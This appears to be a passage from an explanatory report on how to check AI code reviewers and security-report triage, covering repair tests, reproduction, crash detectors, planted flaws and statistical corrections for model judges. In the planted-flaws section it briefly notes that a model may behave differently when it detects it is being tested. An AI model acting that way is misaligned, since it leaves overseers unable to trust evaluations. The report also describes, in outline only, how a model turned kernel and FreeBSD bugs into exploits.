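Asking for reasons can also change the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models whether short Python programs met a written requirement. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, the share of correct programs that the models rejected rose by an average of about 19 percentage points.

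In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and added Java programs. The increase was only 5.4 points. Farrag also found inputs that exposed defects in 79 programs that had been labelled correct and had passed an earlier audit, so some of the models' complaints that had seemed false were true. With the labels corrected, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix.

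Language models used as judges rated 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs as identifying the planted bug. The judges had both versions of each program to compare, and in a separate check they detected all 30 explanations that Farrag had altered to blame the wrong line.

One of the programs was supposed to find the largest number that divides two others. Claude Haiku 5.5 worked through it with 35 and 21. The program replaces 35 with the remainder after dividing by 21, which is 14. It then divides 14 by 21, gets a remainder of 14 again and never finishes. The model proposed swapping the two numbers at each step, after which the program correctly returned 7. A programmer can check every part of this explanation in a minute or two.

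Farrag's 99.5% probably differs from Lu and colleagues' 30% because Farrag's models are newer, the programs are short, and each program comes with a statement of what it should do. A security flaw may depend on code in another file or on what an attacker can control, and it often violates no written requirement. The 99.5% is therefore good evidence about small, self-contained bugs but weak evidence about vulnerability reports.

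### Does acting on the critique improve the work?

Researchers can test a critique by having someone act on it and checking the result, instead of asking a judge whether it is true. *RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by the accuracy of a new solution guided by it. In the photo album example, a tester would apply the suggested patch, log in as a second user and request the private album again. The patch that adds a second login check would fail this test, which would show that the critique's reason was false.

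A good result is not proof that the critique was right, because a capable model might ignore a false explanation and find the real flaw while rewriting the code. The score therefore needs a comparison:

benefit of the critique = accuracy after revising with it − accuracy after revising without it

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that their large models improved their own summaries more when they revised them with well-chosen critiques than when they tried again.

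The method also detects harmful critiques. In Farrag's study, when the models wrongly rejected correct programs, some of their fixes broke those programs. Their fixes for buggy programs passed the tests in 93.1% of cases, or 85.1% where stricter tests were available.

These scores depend on what the tests cover. If no test tries to delete another user's album, a critique that overlooked the deletion flaw would still get full marks. A true critique can also score badly if the person or model acting on it makes a mistake. So a repair test is better evidence that a critique was useful than that it was true or complete.

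### What critiques do to their readers

In the OpenAI studies, critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, but explanations can also make people trust an AI too much. Earlier research on people working with AI, which Liu and Gao review, suggests that explanations reduce misplaced trust when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. In other studies, explanations increased misplaced trust. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces it.

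This may explain much of the difference between good and bad critiques. Readers can quickly test the explanation with 35 and 21. A catalogue number for a known vulnerability looks just as precise, but a reader who recognises it may take it as confirmation without looking it up.

People aren't good at noticing when a persuasive explanation supports a wrong answer. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 participants saw AI answers on subjects such as medicine and law. When the explanation was persuasive, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Explanations that resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics, were among the most misleading. Security reports usually have that style, although experienced maintainers may be harder to fool than the study's participants.

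An explanation can also mislead by presenting a false finding as real. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), four security trainers assessed a model's explanations of a static analyser's warnings. They found the explanations more helpful than the analyser's own messages, especially for less experienced programmers. But when the researchers gave the model false alarms, its explanations still implied that the code was vulnerable.

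When a review omits a problem, the reader has no false claim to notice. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. This becomes more tempting the more often the reviewer is right.

Readers also have limited time. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of people hired to test systems by attacking them, the group with access to language models produced 173% more findings that experts accepted than the group without them. The experts had to examine 411 candidate findings from the first group and 139 from the second, so the share they accepted was only slightly lower for the group with models. But the evidence was often scattered through the reports, and the experts had to piece it together before they could judge whether a claim was true.

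## How can a model's review be checked?

The best check on a single review is to run the reported steps, because the result doesn't depend on how well the report or the review is written. A run can show that an effect is real, but not whether it counts as a vulnerability or how severe it is. A team that wants to know how often a review system is wrong across a queue needs expert decisions on a sample of reports, and a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error.

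### Running the steps

If a maintainer follows the steps in the photo album report from the first section and the private pictures appear, the report's claim is true for the version and settings the maintainer tested.

The maintainer should then repeat the steps on a copy of the program with the missing permission check added. If the pictures still appear, the test was measuring something else. For example, the browser may still have been logged in as the album's owner.

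Software can detect memory errors as a program runs. AddressSanitizer, a tool that programmers build into a test copy of a program, checks reads and writes and stops the program when one touches memory it shouldn't. A model can invent a crash listing, as in the fabricated curl report, but it can't make AddressSanitizer stop a program that behaves correctly. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Firefox 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. With a sample of that size, the false alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, which is far better than any model reviewer has achieved from text alone.

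### What a crash leaves open

A bug that causes a real crash can still be minor. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no section. An attacker can build a frame with so many sections that one of them gets that number, which makes FFmpeg write outside its memory and crash. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the bug critical, because the attacker controls only a few misplaced bytes and they think it would be hard to do more with them than crash the program.

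A crash detector can also make a flaw look less serious than it is. In 2024 an automatic testing tool found a bug in the Linux kernel. The tool's developers had a system that classified the bug as a faulty read, because the detector reports only the first bad access. After that read, the kernel also wrote to the same wrong position, which let an attacker change individual bits of its memory. Mythos Preview later turned this bug into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

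Trying to exploit a flaw can settle some of these questions. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed a flaw in FreeBSD's file server if they had only read the source code, because compilers often add a guard value that stops this kind of attack. Here the compiler was set to guard only functions that stored text characters, and the vulnerable function stored integers. Mythos Preview's working exploit made the missing guard obvious.

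Another open question is whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) describe Creed, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to work out what a function's author assumed and how that assumption could fail. They checked by hand the first finding Creed reported for each of 50 functions, and 13 were false. In ten of those, Creed correctly described what would break the function, but other code prevented it from happening. A crash test that calls a function directly can be wrong in the same way, since it may supply an input that the full program would never pass to that function. The test should therefore start from an input an attacker could control, such as a web request or an uploaded file.

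Running the software also can't show whether its owners intended the behaviour. For example, Mythos reported documented limitations in curl, and reproducing them would only have confirmed that curl behaves as its manual says.

### Flaws that cause no crash

The photo album flaw is a *logic flaw*, a gap between what a program does and what its security rules require. The server runs normally while it sends private pictures to the wrong person. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no check for such flaws as reliable as AddressSanitizer, which is nearly perfect for memory errors. Someone has to write down what the program should never do and then test for it.

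Testing a reported flaw can take some insight. Liu and Böhme describe a sign-in function in PolarLearn, a web application, that returned the same error for an unknown email address as for a wrong password. This is standard practice to stop strangers from learning who has an account. But the function processed the password, which is slow, only if the account existed, so an attacker could tell the two cases apart by timing the replies. A tester who compared only the error messages would have found nothing wrong. To confirm the flaw, the tester would have to send many requests of both kinds and compare how long they took.

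Some rules are specific to one application. Creed missed a flaw in a file-sharing program because it lacked the rule that users who aren't allowed to download a file shouldn't be able to share it. A test can show that such users can share the file, but only the program's owners can say whether that is wrong.

### When the reproduction fails

A failed reproduction is weak evidence that a finding is false. The tester may have installed a different version, as in many of Elastic's failed attempts. They may also have left an optional feature off, or missed a flaw that appears only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment.

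Failed exploits are even weaker evidence, because they depend on the skill of whoever tries. Anthropic gave two models the same set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. A team relying on Opus 4.6 would have concluded that almost none of these flaws were exploitable.

A failure to reproduce a reported flaw is more informative if the same setup can reproduce a known flaw of the same type. Without such a test, the accurate result is "not reproduced", with the version and settings, rather than "invalid".

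Some parts of a review can be tested without running the program. Ordinary software can recompute a CVSS score from its vector, and a separate step can compare each factual claim with the code.

### Blind samples

To measure a whole system, a team randomly samples reports from everything the model has reviewed. The sample must include rejected reports, because a team that rereads only the accepted ones will never find a false rejection. Two experts then judge each report separately, without seeing the model's verdict, which could sway them.

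Liu and Böhme checked a model's decisions against human labels on a small sample. They ran Creed and four other systems on 50 functions with known vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reported finding described the known flaw. Two doctoral students in security then labelled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing GPT-5.4's decisions. The students agreed with each other on all 50, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them on 48 (96%).

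Another sample of 50 would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.96 and n = 50, the interval is (0.998 ± 0.067) / 1.077, or about 87% to 99%, so the judge's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an impossible upper limit of 101% here. With 480 matches out of 500, the Wilson interval would narrow to between 94% and 97%.

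The 96% agreement was also easier to reach because few findings matched a known flaw. Only about 13% of the 912 findings from the five systems did, so a random sample of 50 should contain about seven that GPT-5.4 accepted as matches. In both of its errors, GPT-5.4 rejected a true match. If it accepted seven, the sample held nine true matches and GPT-5.4 recognised 78% of them, with an interval from 45% to 94%. A judge that rejected every finding would have agreed with the students on 41 of the 50, or 82%.

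Liu and Böhme also reread every finding that GPT-5.4 had accepted in the whole study and found only one false acceptance, which is good evidence that the accepted matches are real. They couldn't reread all the rejected findings, which were far more numerous, but they traced two of Creed's 11 apparent misses to errors by the judge.

GPT-5.4 was also comparing findings with known answers, which is much easier than triage. It had the published description of each vulnerability, the developers' explanation of the fix and the fix itself. When Liu and Böhme examined Creed's first findings by hand, 23 of the 50 matched the known flaw, and another 14 described real but unexpected vulnerabilities. A judge that only compares findings with a known answer would count those 14 as failures. The 96% therefore can't be applied to new reports, which have no known answer.

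### Planted flaws and sound reports

Random samples contain few serious flaws, so a team may need to add some. It can remove a permission check from a test copy of its software, write a report about the gap and see whether the model accepts the report. It can also fix the flaw described in an old, correct report and resubmit the report against the fixed version, which makes the report false without changing how well it is written.

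The second kind of test is important because a reviewer that accepts everything would pass the first with a perfect score.

Liu and Böhme used repaired code in this way. Each system examined the flawed version of every function and then the repaired version. All four systems in the table ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| System | Known flaws found, out of 50 | Of these, also reported in the fixed version | Found only in the flawed version |
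|---|---|---|---|
| Creed | 39 | 6 | 66% |
| Extended reasoning | 34 | 8 | 52% |
| One step-by-step prompt | 27 | 0 | 54% |
| Several agents that debate | 21 | 1 | 40% |

Extended reasoning found seven more flaws than the step-by-step prompt. But in eight cases it also reported the flaw after the developers had removed it, so those reports were probably based on something other than the flaw. The two methods perform about equally when the score includes results on the fixed versions.

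People tend to plant the kinds of flaw they already know, so a good score is weak evidence that the model will catch unusual ones. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns about this. Planted reports should therefore arrive through the normal channel and look like the other reports in the queue.

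### Data held back from tuning

A team that improves its instructions by studying the model's errors needs different reports for the final test. NAAIMES calls using the same reports for both one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five items for first experiments, then 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It adds that the number of items matters more than the percentages.

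A team with 400 labelled reports might hold back 100 to test the model. If the model judged 84 of those correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 76% to 90%.

For triage, holding back the most recent reports for the final test is usually better than holding back a random selection. Several people may report the same flaw within days of each other, and a random split can put one copy in the tuning set and another in the test set. Testing on recent reports also measures how well the system handles the current mix of tools and writing styles. But each time the team looks at the results and changes the instructions, the next score on the same reports becomes less trustworthy.

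### Correcting for a biased reviewer

Suppose a model has accepted 88.6% of a large queue, and the team wants to know how many of the reports are valid. The 88.6% includes invalid reports that the model accepted and leaves out valid ones that it rejected. If the team knows how often the model makes each mistake, it can estimate the number of valid reports from the share accepted. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

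*Sensitivity* is another name for the model's recall on valid reports, and *specificity* for its recall on invalid ones. The accepted reports are a mixture of the two groups:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the HackerOne study, GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 0.912 and a specificity of 0.275. The estimate is (0.886 + 0.275 − 1) / (0.912 + 0.275 − 1) = 0.161 / 0.187, or about 86%, which matches the share of valid reports in that study.

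The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the divisor is so small. GPT-5 would accept 72.5% of a queue with no valid reports and 91.2% of a queue with nothing else. Every possible true rate from 0% to 100% has to fit between those two figures, so a small error in any input becomes a large error in the result:

| Change to the inputs | Estimated share of valid reports |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
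| GPT-5 accepts 87.6% of the queue | 81% |
| GPT-5 accepts 89.6% of the queue | 91% |
| Sensitivity is 0.892 | 96% |
| Sensitivity is 0.932 | 78% |

If a team estimated GPT-5's sensitivity and specificity from 100 valid and 100 invalid reports, the formula Lee and colleagues give implies a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Having the model review more of the queue wouldn't reduce this margin, because the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. A model that judged 90% of each kind correctly would have a divisor of 0.8 and a margin of about 6 points.

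Experts could instead label 200 reports drawn at random from the queue and estimate the share that are valid, with a margin of about 5 points. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is a better use of expert time. If the model is equally accurate on valid and invalid reports, it must judge at least about 85% of each correctly. At 90%, the correction is better only if between 17% and 83% of the queue is valid. The researchers tested seven models on people's choices between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier set.

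The correction is more useful when the labels already exist and the queue keeps changing. The formula still works when the share of valid reports rises or falls, as long as the model's error rates stay the same. But those rates may change as model-written reports replace older ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where correcting for a judge's errors made the estimate worse. Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Mistral was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and when Fiedler corrected both with the same error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind. The 95% interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, excluded the true difference, and nothing in it indicated that the correction had failed.

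Fiedler recommends reporting the divisor, known as Youden's J, and measuring it separately for each source of answers. For triage, that could mean separate figures for reports that people wrote and reports that models wrote. He also had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the experts' labels:

estimate = share valid in the expert sample + λ × (share the model accepts in the queue − share it accepts in the sample)

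The weight λ depends on how good the model is. For GPT-5 it would be about 0.22. If experts found 84% of a sample valid, and GPT-5 accepted 87% of that sample and 88.6% of the queue, the estimate would be 84% + 0.22 × (88.6% − 87%), or about 84.4%. A useless model gets a weight of zero, which leaves the experts' figure unchanged. In the biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 5.

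None of these methods identifies which verdicts are wrong. A team can learn that 14% of the reports in its queue are invalid without knowing which ones.

### Could the model replace one of the experts?

Experts disagree with each other, so a model that disagrees with some of their labels may still be as good as another expert. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test, which needs at least three people who have judged the same 50 to 100 items.

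With three experts, the test first sets one aside, say Ana. For each report, it compares how well Ana and the model each agree with the other two experts. Suppose that on 100 reports, Ana and the model tie on 70, Ana agrees better on 18 and the model agrees better on 12. The model is then at least as good as Ana on 82% of reports, and Ana is at least as good as the model on 88%.

Ana is 6 points ahead, but the test allows for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled workers and 10 for crowd workers. The model wins against Ana if her lead is significantly smaller than the allowance, which it is here (p ≈ 0.006). The test then repeats the comparison for the other two experts, adjusting for multiple tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

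Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. All six models are now old, and none of the data came from security work.

The 20-point allowance is too generous for most triage. Suppose three experts agree completely on 200 reports and find 86% of them valid. A reviewer that accepts everything ties with each expert on the valid reports and loses on the other 14%. With 200 reports, that 14-point deficit is below the allowance by a statistically significant margin, so the reviewer passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for lopsided labels, which a triage team would need.

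*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version from some of the same researchers, avoids this failure. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's and measures how much the agreement within the group changes. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and allows disagreement to rise by no more than 10%. In the example with three unanimous experts, replacing one label per item with the accept-everything reviewer's would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.45, so the reviewer would clearly fail.

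The new test also doesn't require the same people to label every item, which helps when a large team shares a queue. The original test can be inconclusive in that situation. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), for example, 288 people each rated only ten pairs of texts, too few to tell whether the model had outperformed any one of them.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 sets of data. Even with the best prompt for each model, models passed the test in only 47% of the pairings. One set contained small pictures with known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the models that passed were the accurate ones. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

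They recommend using the test only where the people agree with each other at an alpha of at least 0.2. Some severity questions would probably fall short, such as the Scope metric in Wunder and colleagues' survey, on which experts agreed hardly more often than chance. A more basic limit of all such tests is that they can't detect mistakes the experts and the model share. If both wrongly believe that a login check also protects private albums, the model will pass.

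### What to publish

NAAIMES recommends checking any model judge against human decisions on a representative sample and reporting the uncertainty. It also advises keeping full logs of the judge's work and recording the model's version, provider and settings, because a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the name. Its guidance mainly covers tests that score models' answers and leaves agents to other documents, but these points apply equally to triage. Fiedler recommends that reports give sensitivity and specificity with intervals, state whether the results have been corrected, and make weaker claims when J is low.

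A hypothetical triage team could meet most of these requirements in two sentences: "Experts who had not seen the model's verdicts judged 200 reports, drawn at random from October's queue, and found 50 valid. The model accepted 45 of the valid reports (90%, interval 79% to 96%) and rejected 120 of the 150 invalid ones (80%, interval 73% to 86%)." A reader could calculate from this that the model's overall accuracy is 82.5%. The reader could also work out what the claim "83% accurate" would leave out, which is that rejecting every report would have scored 75% and that the model may be wrongly rejecting as many as one valid report in five.

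No single check covers every kind of error:

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction, repeated on a fixed copy | A claimed effect that does not occur | Behaviour the owners intended; a real flaw that the test setup can't trigger |
| Crash detector | An invented memory error | Logic flaws; code an attacker can't reach; wrong severity |
| Recomputing the CVSS score | A score that doesn't follow from its vector | A wrong answer within the vector |
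| Comparing each claim with the code | A false reason behind a correct verdict | A problem the review never mentions |
| Blind expert sample | False acceptances and false rejections in ordinary reports | Rare errors; mistakes the experts share |
| Planted flaws | Failure to recognise known types of flaw | Types nobody thought to plant |
| Sound code and false reports mixed in | A reviewer that sees flaws everywhere | Real flaws the reviewer overlooks |
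| Data held back from tuning | Rules that work only on the reports used to write them | Changes in the queue after the test |
| Correction formula | A biased estimate of how many reports are valid | Which verdicts are wrong; error rates that have changed |
| Alternative annotator test | A model that fits the experts' shared view worse than an expert does | Errors the experts share; in its basic form, a reviewer that accepts everything |
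| The same findings written up by several models | Self-preference and family bias | Errors a reviewer makes whoever wrote the report |
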